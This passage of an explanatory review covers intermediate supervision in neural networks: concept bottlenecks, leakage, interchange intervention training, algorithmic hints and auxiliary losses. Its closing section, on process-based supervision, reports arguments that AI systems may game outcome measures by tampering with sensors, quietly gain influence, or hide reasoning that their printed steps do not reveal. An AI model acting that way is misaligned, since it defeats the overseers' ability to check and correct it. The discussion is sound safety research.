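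Inside the network trained with implicit chain of thought, attention formed a tree. At each position, a first-layer head attended mainly to two digits, usually one from each number, and stored information about the pair there. Second-layer heads then collected the pairs needed for the next digit. For c₂, for example, they read from one position with information about a₂ and b₀ and another with information about a₁, b₁, a₀ and b₂. The attention was sparse, as in the networks that learned parity from traces.

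The written working adds up rows (12×4, then 12×30), so it never contains the column totals ĉ_k, but a linear probe recovered ĉ_k much more accurately from this network than from the one trained on answers. The network therefore seems to compute with different partial results from the ones it was trained on.

The network trained with the auxiliary loss built a similar tree, but one of its second-layer heads attended to all the necessary digits at once instead of collecting stored pairs. Bai and colleagues describe the two mechanisms as similar but not necessarily identical. The auxiliary loss trains the network to represent a particular quantity but doesn't distinguish between the several ways of computing it.

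The network's answers probably depend on the supervised sum, since it learned the middle digits only with the target in place. However, the evidence comes from attention patterns, probes and changes to the input digits. Bai and colleagues didn't overwrite the running sum inside the network to check whether the written digit would change to match. Two of the four second-layer heads had no target, so some of the information could have come through them.

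The networks that failed were small and had to answer without writing out any steps. Current frontier models can write out the steps or use a calculator, so these failures are not a limit on them.

### Readable quantities that the answer doesn't use

A network can contain every quantity in a textbook method without passing them on to its answer. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained ten-layer transformers to find one digit of a number in a given base. The input consists of a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and the answer is

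y = ⌊N/B^D⌋ mod B

For N = 255, B = 10 and D = 1, this gives 5, the tens digit, because 255/10 rounds down to 25, and dividing 25 by 10 leaves a remainder of 5. Three networks trained only on answers averaged 99.8% accuracy on combinations of number and base that were not in their training data.

Linear probes recovered the result of each step in the formula. At the D token, R² (the share of a quantity's variation that a probe predicts) was 1.00 for B^D and 0.96 for N/B^D before and after rounding. For the answer itself, R² reached 0.94 in a late layer at an output position. A linear formula applied directly to N, B and D reached only 0.25 to 0.50. On their own, these results suggest that the network follows the formula.

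But some of these quantities were almost as readable in untrained networks with random weights. For the quotients, training closed at most a third of the gap between the untrained network's R² and a perfect score. High probe accuracy can therefore come partly from the architecture and the way the input is written.

Darade and Thorat then used activation patching to test what the output positions read from the position of D. In every layer, they replaced what was read there with the corresponding activations for a second input. Suppose the first input is the example above and the second is the same except that N = 981. The second quotient rounds down to 98, so if this route carried the quotient, the answer should change from 5 to 8. In the experiment, swaps between inputs that differed only in N, or only in B, never changed the answer. When the inputs differed only in D, the network gave the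 second input's answer in 99.8% of cases.

The output positions therefore take the digit position from this route and don't use the quotients that a probe can find there. Darade and Thorat also searched for a small set of attention links that could do the task. About a fifth of the candidate links were enough for 93.4% accuracy, and in this reduced network N, B and D travelled mostly along separate routes that met only at the output. Darade and Thorat didn't analyse the computation at the output, so the network might still compute a quotient there.

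If a designer had made the quotient an intermediate target at the position of D, a linear head could have predicted it fairly well before any training. But the trained network didn't use the quotient from that position to produce its answers.

### How the output format affects what the network computes

The format of the answer also influences which quantities a network computes, and when. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) trained four-layer transformers on three-digit addition. Some networks wrote the sum as a single token, such as "578", and others wrote one token per digit. The study varied the input format separately, which gave four combinations.

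In the main experiment, numbers were written last digit first, so a network that wrote one digit at a time gave the sum of 347 and 231 as 8, 7, 5. Baeumel and colleagues placed probes at the equals sign, just before the answer. In networks that wrote one digit at a time, a probe could read the 8, but its accuracy on the other two digits was close to the 10% expected by chance. In networks that wrote the whole sum at once, probes could read all three digits by the last layer. The input format made little difference to this pattern.

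Baeumel and colleagues explain this with a "minimal computation hypothesis", which holds that training directly pressures a network to compute only what the next token requires. When the answer starts with the hundreds digit, predicting that digit requires the network to anticipate carries from later digits. In 347 + 258 = 605, for example, the first digit is 6 instead of 5 only because of a carry. In this version of the task, probe accuracy for the second digit of the answer rose from 11% to 29% in networks that read single digits, and from 12% to 69% in those that read whole numbers.

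The output format affected learning too. Networks that wrote single digits learned quickly and reliably, while those that wrote whole sums often didn't. The input format seems to have mattered as well. Among the selected best networks that wrote whole sums, accuracy was 98.9% for those that read single digits and only 85.3% for those that read whole numbers.

A hidden-layer target might therefore train the network to represent a concept before the network would use it. For example, a target for the tens digit at the equals sign would make that digit readable there, but the network could still compute the digit again one token later without using the earlier copy.

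### Forcing the answer through the concepts

One way to make a network use a concept is to remove every other route to the answer, as Gülçehre and Bengio did in their main Pentomino experiment. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a general method. One part of the network, g, predicts a list of named concepts from the input x, and a second part, f, predicts the answer from those concepts alone, so the output is f(g(x)).

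They compared three ways of training the two parts. In independent training, f learns to predict the answer from the true concepts, and g separately learns to predict the concepts. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions. Joint training minimises the error on the answer plus λ times the error on the concepts, as with any auxiliary loss.

One task was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space. The other was to identify 200 species of bird from photographs, using 112 concepts such as wing colour. The table shows the root-mean-square error for the grades and the percentage of birds misidentified.

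| Training | X-ray grade | Bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Bottleneck, sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Bottleneck, joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Auxiliary loss, no bottleneck | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On the bird task, the network with an auxiliary loss and no bottleneck made the fewest errors. But changing its predicted concepts has no effect on its answer, because it computes both from the same hidden layer. With a bottleneck network, a doctor who sees that the network has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur can correct that concept and get a new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with their true values. Correcting two concepts reduced the X-ray error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

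Forcing the answer through the concepts also made the networks less dependent on the background. In a further experiment, each species appeared against one kind of background in training and a different kind in testing. The network without concepts misclassified 62.7% of the test pictures, while the bottleneck networks misclassified 48–50%. The concepts helped because many species share each one, so a concept such as black wings appeared against many backgrounds.

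A bottleneck doesn't guarantee that the network uses the concepts as intended. When Koh and colleagues trained both parts of an X-ray network jointly with a low weight on the concepts (λ = 0.01), replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. The second part of the network received only the units named after concepts, but it had learned to use other information in them.

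### Leakage through the bottleneck

A concept such as "black wings" is either true or false, but the unit that represents it can take any value. Suppose it outputs 2.1 for crows and 2.6 for ravens. Both values clearly indicate black wings, but the second part of the network can use the difference to tell the species apart. Researchers call this information leakage.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the concept loss, which requires each unit to contain its concept but doesn't stop the unit from containing other information. A single unit could even encode the whole image and still satisfy the loss.

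Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives a formal definition using mutual information, I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If Ĉ_i is the network's representation of concept i, C_i is its true value and Y is the answer, the representation leaks information about the answer when

I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)

It can also leak information about other concepts. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) gave an early warning, using the same X-ray and bird data. As Espinosa Zarlenga recounts, maps of the pixels that influenced each prediction showed that a network could predict a concept accurately without relying only on the features that define it.

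A bottleneck with enough concepts can give good accuracy even if the concepts are meaningless. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) considers pictures represented by vectors of length d, where a linear classifier can separate the classes. If the "concepts" are random directions in that space, the classes very probably remain separable once the number of concepts is roughly proportional to d. As a remedy, the paper proposes arranging the decisions in a tree with m branching points, each with its own concepts, so that about m times as many random concepts would be needed.

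A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four designs as the information each predicted concept carried about the answer beyond what the concept's true value carried. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052, two designs with more flexibility scored about 0.1, and an energy-based model scored 0.002. The energy-based model predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concepts didn't have to carry extra information.

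### Closing the leak or training around it

The simplest way to reduce leakage is to round each concept to yes or no before the second part of the network receives it. Almudévar and colleagues instead add a third term to the loss, which penalises a unit for containing any information about the picture beyond its concept. For a yes-or-no concept, this penalty amounts to the squared distance between the unit's value and a fixed number, +3 for yes and −3 for no. In the bird example, crows and ravens would both have to produce a value near 3, so the difference between 2.1 and 2.6 would disappear.

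Removing leakage can lower accuracy if the concepts don't contain everything the answer depends on. Espinosa Zarlenga trained networks on the bird task with only 22 concepts. A strict bottleneck with independent training classified 47.6% of the pictures correctly, while a network with 500 extra units that had no assigned meaning reached 73.3%.

The extra units let the network bypass the concepts, so Espinosa Zarlenga added a loss that encourages it to use them. This loss penalizes wrong answers when the true concepts replace all the predicted ones. With it, correcting concepts improved the network's answers. Of the network's five largest weights for each species, an average of 4.3 were also among the strict bottleneck's five largest, compared with 2.0 without the loss.

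The loss worked even without a direct target for the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga chose 22 hidden units in an ordinary network and overwrote them with true concept values while the network learned to predict the answer. After training, correcting these units improved the network's answers. The units' own activations also tracked the concepts fairly well, so training the later layers to respond to a concept had led the earlier layers to represent it.

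According to Espinosa Zarlenga, leakage can be benign if the extra units contain all the information about the answer that the concepts lack, and if information about each concept is located in the units that a correction changes. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that these conditions can't guarantee useful corrections, because the result also depends on what the second part of the network has learned.

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proved that a correction can increase the error by any amount, even if the second condition holds exactly and the first is arbitrarily close to holding. For example, suppose a network often misreads wing colour in fog, and an extra unit detects fog. The second part might learn to reverse the predicted colour whenever that unit is active. If a person then corrects the colour, the network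 reverses the correct value.

In practice, people usually correct only a few concepts, a case that Espinosa Zarlenga's loss doesn't cover. Verghese and colleagues tested this on the bird pictures with 80 different sets of 50 concepts, correcting the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, the network did better after all the corrections than before any of them. But in 91.2% of the orders, its error rose above its starting level at some point.

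They therefore added a penalty on every increase in the loss that results from correcting one more concept:

L_mono = average of max(0, loss after the correction − loss before it)

This reduced the share of orders that made the network worse at some point to 51.4%, and the harm was usually very small. The average largest increase in loss fell by 93%, from 0.0054 to 0.0004, and accuracy stayed at about 78%. The corrections came in random order in both training and testing, whereas an expert would probably start with the concepts that look most important or most clearly wrong.

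### Training the network on swapped activations

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, made the causal test itself into a training objective. Their method, interchange intervention training, requires a simple program that solves the task in the intended way. Each intermediate variable in the program corresponds to a chosen group of activations in the network. Training then repeats these steps:

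1. Choose two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Run the program on the base, but give one variable the value it has for the source. The result is the correct label.
3. Run the network on the base, but copy the corresponding activations from its run on the source. Train it to output the label from step 2.

For the three shapes, this turns the test of replacing the triangle's code with a square's into a training example labeled "yes".

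Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that computes "x AND y". Its two hidden units are h₁ = 0.45x + 0.05y and h₂ = 0.05x + 0.5y, and it outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1, which gives the correct output for all four inputs. In the intended program, h₁ stands for x and h₂ for y. Suppose the base input is x = 0, y = 1, and h₁ is replaced with its value from the source input x = 1, y = 0. The program then has two true values and returns "true", but the network's sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so it outputs "false". Over all possible swaps, the network's output matches the program's 81.25% of the time. A single training update on one swap raised this to 100% without changing the network's outputs on ordinary inputs.

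If the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the network must respond to these swaps exactly as the program does. This rules out two problems that other methods don't. If the network had another route to the answer, it would still respond to the base's original value after the swap. If the activations leaked extra information that affected the answer, two sources with the same concept value could produce different answers. Either problem would increase the loss. In practice, though, training uses only a sample of the pairs, and the loss doesn't reach zero.

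One experiment used pictures of four handwritten digits in a grid. The top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer: 0–3 means top right, 4–6 bottom left and 7–9 bottom right. The training pictures left out certain digits in certain places, such as 1, 2 and 3 in the top right, and the test measured whether the network could answer correctly when those digits appeared there. The table shows accuracy on the test pictures and the share of swaps after which the network agreed with the program.

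| Training | Test accuracy | Agreement after swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Auxiliary loss on the four digits | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| New pictures made by recombining digits | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Swaps within the same position only | 0.1% | 16.9% |
| Swaps between any positions | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Swaps between any positions and auxiliary loss | 96.0% | 96.6% |

The auxiliary loss trained the network to make all four digits readable, but did not improve test accuracy by itself. Swapping was also not enough unless digits could move between positions. These swaps could put a 2 in the top right, where it never appeared in the original training pictures. Recombining the pictures themselves had a similar effect, so much of the benefit probably came from adding these missing combinations.

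A language task shows more clearly that a network can be accurate without computing its answer through the intended variable. The network had to decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and the program's single variable was the relation between two corresponding phrases. Training on recombined sentences gave perfect accuracy, but the network rarely agreed with the program after swaps. Interchange intervention training brought both accuracy and agreement close to 100% when the variable was in layer 6 or later.

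The results depend on where the designer places each variable. In the digit task, layers close to the output didn't work, and in the language task the first few layers did worse than later ones. In a third task, where a network had to follow commands to move around a grid, the location and the way inputs were paired both substantially affected performance. Even the best method succeeded on only 15% of tests with a new direction of travel and 26% of those that needed longer routes. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which used the method to predict glucose in patients with type 1 diabetes, also notes that different placements can give different results. *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training* (2022) applied the method to language models that read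 pieces of words, to teach them about individual letters. Its tasks included reversing and unscrambling words.

The method also requires a correct answer for every swap. Some tasks always have one: any three shapes either match or don't, and any two digits have a product. But if the base is a robin and the swap gives it a crow's wing colour, the result may not be any known species, in which case no program can supply the right label.

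## When does supervising the steps make a network worse?

A network can learn exactly the steps it is taught and still do worse than one trained without them. *When Intermediate Supervision Doesn’t Help*, a 2026 study of maze solving, compared recurrent convolutional networks trained end to end, from the finished solution alone, with networks also trained on the steps of a systematic search strategy. The networks trained on steps reproduced the strategies on test mazes but did worse than the end-to-end networks on every test of generalisation. Their performance collapsed for every strategy on mazes with a different topology (a different pattern of connections between the passages).

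### What maze networks learn without step targets

A recurrent convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in a picture, then runs the same layers again on the result, so it can run for longer on a larger maze. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022) describes a network that trained only on 9×9 mazes, with 30 iterations, and whose training included no search steps. It then solved an 801×801 maze using 10,000 iterations.

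A researcher at FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation, trained a network of this design and described its method in *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*. A cell with only one open neighbour can't lie on the path unless it is the start or the goal, so the network can rule it out. The neighbour may then become a dead end too, and the network continues filling cells until only the path is left. It can fill all the dead ends at the same time, and each decision depends only on nearby cells, which suits a convolution.

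*TACIT* (2026) describes another maze network trained without search steps. Its attention connects all patches of the picture to each other from the first layer, and its solutions seemed to form from both ends of the maze at once.

Depth-first search follows one corridor at a time and backs up when it gets stuck. A network that imitates it changes only a few cells per iteration, although the network could update the whole maze each time. This may explain some of the harm from step targets, but it doesn't apply equally to every strategy. Breadth-first search, for example, spreads outward from the start in all directions, which a convolution can do efficiently.

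The collapse on other topologies is weaker evidence against step targets, because end-to-end networks have the same problem. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) tested two such networks. Both handled larger mazes with enough iterations but failed when the type of maze changed. One had approximately learned to fill dead ends, which doesn't work in mazes with loops because cells on a loop always keep two open neighbours. But a textbook search algorithm works on any maze, so the networks that collapsed after learning search steps had probably learned to imitate those steps on familiar mazes rather than the general rule behind them.

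### Hints in the CLRS benchmark

Much more evidence comes from CLRS, a benchmark of 30 classical algorithms. It presents every problem as a graph. For sorting, each node is an element of the list. A graph neural network passes messages between the nodes and updates a vector for each one, using the same weights at every step.

In CLRS, "hints" are the algorithm's internal states. For bubble sort, a hint gives the current order of the elements and the two positions to compare next. A small output head, or decoder, predicts the hint at each step, and training minimises

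L = L_output + Σ_t L_hint(t)

The network usually uses its predicted hint as part of the input to the next step. It trains on inputs of up to 16 elements, and the standard test uses 64.

When a network's predictions are fed back into it, errors can accumulate, as they do in written traces. Insertion sort takes about 15 steps on a list of 16 and 63 on a list of 64, so a network that gets 99% of steps right and never recovers from a mistake correctly completes 86% of the short runs but only 53% of the long ones. An error can also put the network in a state that did not occur in training, where its next steps are probably less accurate. Training the network on its own predicted hints exposes it to some of its mistakes, but only on small inputs.

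*Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2023) compared networks with and without hints on 18 of the algorithms. It also included Hint-ReLIC, a more elaborate way of using hints, from *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation* (Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues, 2023). The table shows average scores out of 100 for some of the algorithms.

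| Algorithm | Standard hints | No hints | No hints, modified network | Hint-ReLIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heapsort | 32.1 | 68.5 | 90.7 | 95.2 |
| Insertion sort | 75.3 | 77.3 | 90.7 | 92.7 |
| Binary search | 74.6 | 93.2 | 85.3 | 89.7 |
| Articulation points (nodes whose removal splits a graph) | 88.9 | 82.0 | 94.6 | 98.5 |
| Floyd–Warshall (shortest paths between all pairs) | 46.5 | 40.8 | 42.2 | 72.2 |

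Removing the hints raised the average score on 12 of the 18 algorithms, although some of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova had also noticed that predicting a hint and feeding it back gives the network an extra round of computation, which the usual network without hints lacks. They restored this round without setting a target for its contents, removed information about each element's position where the answer didn't depend on it, and changed the number of steps. With these changes, the network without hints beat the standard network with hints on 14 of the algorithms. Some of the changes might have helped a network with hints too, so the first comparison better isolates the effect of removing hints.

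Their best sorting score, 98.7, came from a looser intermediate target. The lists (3, 9, 5) and (1, 8, 2) have the same relative order, so any comparison-based sorting method treats them identically. An extra loss trained the network to give matching elements of such lists similar vectors at every step. This guides the intermediate computation without requiring a particular sorting algorithm.

Hint-ReLIC uses a related idea but keeps the hints. Bubble sort compares two elements at a time, so changing the others shouldn't affect its next step. Bevilacqua and colleagues trained the network to predict the same next step after such changes, which improved results on larger inputs by up to three times. Hint-ReLIC also scored higher than every version without hints on nine of the 17 algorithms for which Rodionov and Prokhorenkova list results for both. So hints can be useful, but predicting them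 is a poor way to use them on many tasks.

Yu, Zeng and Ye (2026), in *FloydNet*, introduced a newer architecture that keeps a vector for every pair of nodes instead of every node. It averaged 96.6% across all 30 algorithms in the benchmark, compared with 76–83% for three earlier graph networks. Removing hints improved results on most tasks, and the advantage of removing them continued on inputs of up to 256 nodes. But the networks without hints had 32 to 80 layers and those with hints had eight, so some of the gain may have come from the extra depth.

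### A sequential method in a parallel network

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova compared a network's predictions after each step with its final answer to see how hints affected the computation. On insertion sort without hints, almost all the elements had their final positions after the first few steps. With hints, the hint decoder's predictions changed more gradually, as they would in a sequential algorithm, but the decoder for the final answer predicted the answer poorly from these intermediate states. The network may have been learning the hints and the answer as two separate tasks.

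Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, found an even weaker connection. They trained the official CLRS network on insertion sort for 1,000 updates. The loss on the final answer dropped quickly, while the hint loss barely changed. When they applied the final decoder before the last step on 64 lists of 16 elements, it gave a fully sorted list in 32 cases at step 4 and in 52 by step 10, although insertion sort itself never finished before step 14.

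Mylonas and Spyropoulos call this "rush-to-output" behaviour. It shows that the answer was available early, but not how the network found it. The training was also short. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova used up to 10,000 updates, which may be why their network followed the hints more closely. In both studies, though, the network seems to have reached its answer without going through the hints.

The same sequential steps can work very well when the network has no other way to compute the answer. Mylonas and Spyropoulos built a second network that reduces each node's vector to one of six labels after every step, such as "the element now being inserted". Only these labels and the numbers being sorted pass to the next step. After training on lists of 16 numbers, the network correctly sorted all the test lists of 64 and 128. The Yandex Research page *Neural algorithmic reasoning* describes a similar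 design for other algorithms, with perfect test scores and a way to prove that the learned algorithm is correct on any input.

These networks have much of the algorithm built in. In the insertion sort network, values can move only one place at a time, and the program supplies the result of every comparison. The network still needed an additional target for whether the current element had reached its place. Without that target, it sorted no lists correctly, even at length 16, although it had the necessary information. A sequential target therefore seems to harm a parallel network mainly when the network has a shorter route to the answer and must also learn the prescribed steps.

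### Does the target use up capacity?

An intermediate target might also take up weights and dimensions that the main task needs, which should matter most in small networks. Bridge, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Diminishing Returns in Self-Supervised Learning*, trained an image transformer with five million parameters to label the regions of a picture. Adding an image-classification stage before the final task consistently lowered performance. This fits the capacity explanation, but the extra stage may also have replaced useful features with less useful ones. The classification target was also used only in its own stage, so it did not compete with the main task throughout training.

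In other cases the target seems to have been in the wrong place. Kou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *iMacHSR* that using the same loss for middle and output layers makes the middle layers specialise in the final answer too early. This may be why Romero and colleagues' 19-layer student failed to learn when they put class labels on its middle. *Deep Supervision with Intermediate Concepts* (2018) gives a theoretical argument that supervising concepts in the wrong order doesn't improve generalisation. With the three Pentomino shapes, the order would be wrong if the target for the shape names were placed above the layer that compares the shapes, and a larger network would have the same problem.

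### When the two gradients conflict

A designer can measure whether an auxiliary loss is working against the main task at a given moment. Let g be the gradient of the main loss and a the gradient of the auxiliary loss, both with respect to the weights that the two tasks share. One update with step size η and auxiliary weight λ moves these weights by −η(g + λa). For a small step, the main loss changes by about

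ΔL_task ≈ −η·‖g‖·(‖g‖ + λ·‖a‖·cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the gradients. If cos θ is positive, the auxiliary loss speeds up progress on the main task. If it is negative, it slows progress down, and a large enough λ makes the main loss rise. Suppose both gradients have length 1 and cos θ is −0.6. At λ = 1, the main loss falls 40% as fast as it would without the target. At λ = 2, it rises.

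Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, used this cosine to detect when an auxiliary loss helps the main one. They proved that their method converges to a critical point of the main loss, where the gradient is zero, but this point may not be a good solution. They also showed that the method was useful in supervised and reinforcement learning.

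*Self-Supervised Generalisation with Meta Auxiliary Learning* (2019) suggests how to interpret the cosine. At −1 the auxiliary labels work against the main task, at 0 they have no effect on it, and at 1 they teach the same features as the main task and so add nothing. By this reading, the best labels have a cosine between 0 and 1.

However, the cosine describes only the next small update. In parity, the gradient from the final label contains almost no information about which bits matter, so its cosine with a useful gradient from step labels will be close to zero at first, even though the step labels make the task learnable. A target can also briefly slow progress on the main task while the network learns a feature that helps later. A cosine that stays negative late in training is more worrying, because the target has had time to help.

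### Help that later becomes a constraint

This change over time is clearest in image generation. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and creates new ones by starting from pure noise and gradually cleaning it up. *Representation Alignment for Generation* (2024) compared the hidden layers of diffusion transformers with those of DINOv2, a vision network that learned to represent pictures without labels. The similarity grew with model size and training time, but was still weak after seven million steps.

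The remedy, known as REPA, trains a middle layer of the diffusion model to match the teacher network. For each patch n of a picture, let y_n be DINOv2's vector for the clean picture and h_n the diffusion model's vector for a noisy version. A small extra network r translates h_n into the teacher's space, and the auxiliary loss is

L_align = −average over n of cos(y_n, r(h_n))

REPA speeds up early training considerably, but *REPA Works Until It Doesn't* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that the benefit later fades and can reverse. Turning off the REPA loss after 400,000 updates gave better images than leaving it on, but turning it off after 100,000 gave worse ones.

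They measured the angle between the alignment gradient and the denoising gradient in the model's eighth block, using 960 pictures. For pictures with little noise, the cosine was positive during the first 200,000 updates, fell towards zero over the next 200,000 and then became negative. Even at 100,000 updates the agreement was slight, with cosines between 0.006 and 0.069, or angles of at least 86 degrees. Random directions among millions of weights would usually be even closer to a right angle, so the early agreement was probably real, but the later conflict may not explain all of the harm.

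Wang, Zhao and colleagues attribute the conflict to a difference between the two networks' tasks. DINOv2, the teacher, learned to recognise what is in a picture and discards fine detail, which a generator must eventually produce. Two results support this explanation. The gradients were better aligned when the picture was still very noisy and the model was determining its general layout. And when the teacher received only blurred pictures, the early improvement was almost the same, so the teacher's fine detail hadn't contributed much.

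Their own method, HASTE, also aligns the attention patterns of the two networks, then turns off both targets partway through training. The table shows results for their largest model in FID, which measures how much the statistics of generated pictures differ from those of real ones, so lower is better.

| Alignment turned off after | FID at 400,000 updates | FID at 500,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
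| 250,000 updates | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| 400,000 updates | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| Never | 5.5 | 8.1 |

Stopping alignment early gave a worse result than continuing it at 400,000 updates, but the best result at 500,000. The scores fluctuate a good deal during training, so a single pair of checkpoints is weak evidence. Two smaller models did improve with an early stop, with FID falling from 21.3 to 19.6 and from 8.9 to 7.9. Keeping alignment throughout was worse than removing it early, but still much better than never using it. Without alignment, the largest model had an FID of 14.8 at 500,000 updates.

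A poorly chosen target can also dominate training from the start. In *No Other Representation Component Is Needed* (2025), a diffusion transformer uses its own representation of a less noisy version of the picture as a target. Performance suffered when the difference in noise between the two versions was too large. The paper suggests that training then optimized mainly for the alignment loss instead of generation.

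Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *What Visual Generators Need from Teachers* that alignment helps where a linear formula can't recover the teacher's features from the student's, not where the two networks are already similar. Their method, RARE, chooses the teacher layer whose features are hardest to recover this way and phases the loss out once the average distance to that layer stops falling. It outperformed seven other alignment methods, including REPA and HASTE. The distance is easier to track than a gradient angle, but it measures what the student can still learn from the teacher, not whether the main task needs it.

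### Tests a designer can run

The most basic check is a comparison with an end-to-end baseline that has the same depth, number of steps and amount of tuning. The baseline should also keep any extra computation that comes with the target, such as the feedback step in CLRS. A run with shuffled intermediate labels, like Caruana's in the driving task, shows whether a gain depends on what the labels mean.

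The comparison also needs several random seeds. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, trained 23 copies of a network that differed only in their seed, and six failed a difficult test. At that failure rate, a designer who trained three copies would have a 40% chance of seeing no failures. With ten copies, the chance would be about 5%.

Designers can usefully compare an auxiliary weight λ of zero, a constant λ and several schedules that lower λ to zero. The gradient cosine or the distance to the target can help them decide when to stop, but the HASTE results show why they should evaluate each schedule at several later points. Turning the target off has a drawback for anyone who wanted it to make the network easier to check, because nothing in the objective then keeps the concept in its layer. Causal interventions therefore have to use the final network,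 not the network as it was when the target was turned off.

Perfect accuracy on the intermediate targets may not carry over beyond the training distribution, so tests outside it matter. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi studied breadth-first search, where the hint at each step is the set of nodes reached so far. They trained networks on 6,000 graphs of at most 16 nodes, and in 99% of these graphs no node was more than five steps from the start. The six networks that failed on much larger graphs had reproduced every hint on every training graph. On the larger graphs, their outputs were perfect at first, but then they marked nodes as reached before the search had got to them. The experiment didn't include networks trained without hints, so it shows that hints didn't prevent this failure, but not whether they caused it.

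The cause was an input giving the number of neighbours of each node. An unusually high number gradually pushed the hidden state away from its values in training. One network made its first error after 48 steps with the input set to 1.6, after 16 steps at 1.9 and after two at 3.0. Resetting the hidden state every four steps, while keeping the list of reached nodes, repaired five of the six networks.

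Larger test graphs alone might not have revealed the problem. In the benchmark's random graphs, the farthest node is only about four steps from the start on average, even with 800 nodes. All 23 networks solved sparse mazes where the farthest node was up to about 400 steps away. The early errors appeared on graphs that were both deep and densely connected, a combination missing from the benchmark's test sets. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi recommend testing on deep graphs, including dense ones, and checking whether any input or sum over neighbours goes beyond its range in training. Adding 200 dense graphs to the training set removed every failure in their main network.

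## Does training on written reasoning steps shape the hidden computation?

When a model writes its intermediate steps as text, people can check them without a probe. This makes process-level targets attractive to anyone who wants to know how an AI system reaches its decisions. But the written steps are also outputs that the model computes in its hidden layers, and a target on the text doesn't specify how the model computes them.

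### The case for supervising the process

In 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, whose organisation Ought was building an AI research assistant, argued in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* that people should supervise how AI systems work instead of only their results. They described a spectrum. At one end, a single signal about the final result adjusts every part of a system. At the other, people divide a task into steps they understand and supervise each step directly. For example, to find out whether iron supplements would help a particular person, a system might clarify the question, search for studies, discard those with serious flaws or the wrong kind of participants, and summarise the rest. People could give examples and feedback for each step.

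Stuhlmüller and Byun gave two main reasons. Some important tasks, such as forecasting decades ahead, have no usable outcome data because nobody can wait that long to grade the results. And a capable system trained on outcomes may learn to game the measure, for instance by tampering with the sensors that record success. They compared their approach to engineers' trust in the James Webb Space Telescope, which came from understanding its parts and the plan for deploying it rather than from watching many similar telescopes succeed.

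They conceded that neural networks are always trained on outcomes to some extent, because training gives each layer whatever weights make the whole network work. Their example was MuZero, which learned to play Go and chess. One of its components looks like a model of the game, but training optimises all the components together, so that component needn't represent the game in a way people can interpret. They also expected constant pressure to train the parts of any system together, since this nearly always improves the overall score. The parts then gradually lose their separate meanings, as happened in the X-ray network that Koh and colleagues trained jointly with a low weight on the concepts.

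The proposal therefore depends on keeping the steps small, because a model that can do only a little hidden computation between readable steps can do less reasoning that nobody sees.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, pointed out that each written step is itself an outcome. Suppose an AI system is designing a cheaper laser sensor for cars, and it alternates between thinking and printing a proposed step. The printouts look like a process, but each one results from hidden computation that the auditors can't inspect, so the auditors are still grading outcomes, only more often. Byrnes distinguishes the plan, which is what the trainers do, from the hope that the printouts describe everything important that the system is doing.

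Most of Byrnes's evaluation concerns a version of the proposal by Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk. This version doesn't limit the hidden computation. The system may think for hours, as long as it can't affect the outside world while thinking. It then proposes an action, and people sometimes judge the proposal before anyone carries it out. Training adjusts only the thinking that led to that proposal. *MONA*, a later form of the idea, shares the central rule that approval can draw on forecasts or long research into an action's likely effects, but not on what happens after someone takes the action.

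Byrnes agrees that Karnofsky's rule solves one problem. Ordinary outcome training may reward a system for gaining money or influence in ways its trainers don't notice. Under the rule, the benefits of such actions never reach the training signal. But the rule doesn't make the hidden thinking match the printouts. Byrnes expects a capable system to develop goals that extend beyond the next audit, because expectations about the future help it predict what the auditors will approve.

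He also thinks the audits would be very burdensome. Suppose a system designing an aircraft proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. An auditor can't judge this proposal without knowing a lot about the design so far. The system has no stake in the project itself, so the audit would have to pick out the one useful question among thousands of similar ones. Audits would also discourage good actions whose reasons people can't follow.

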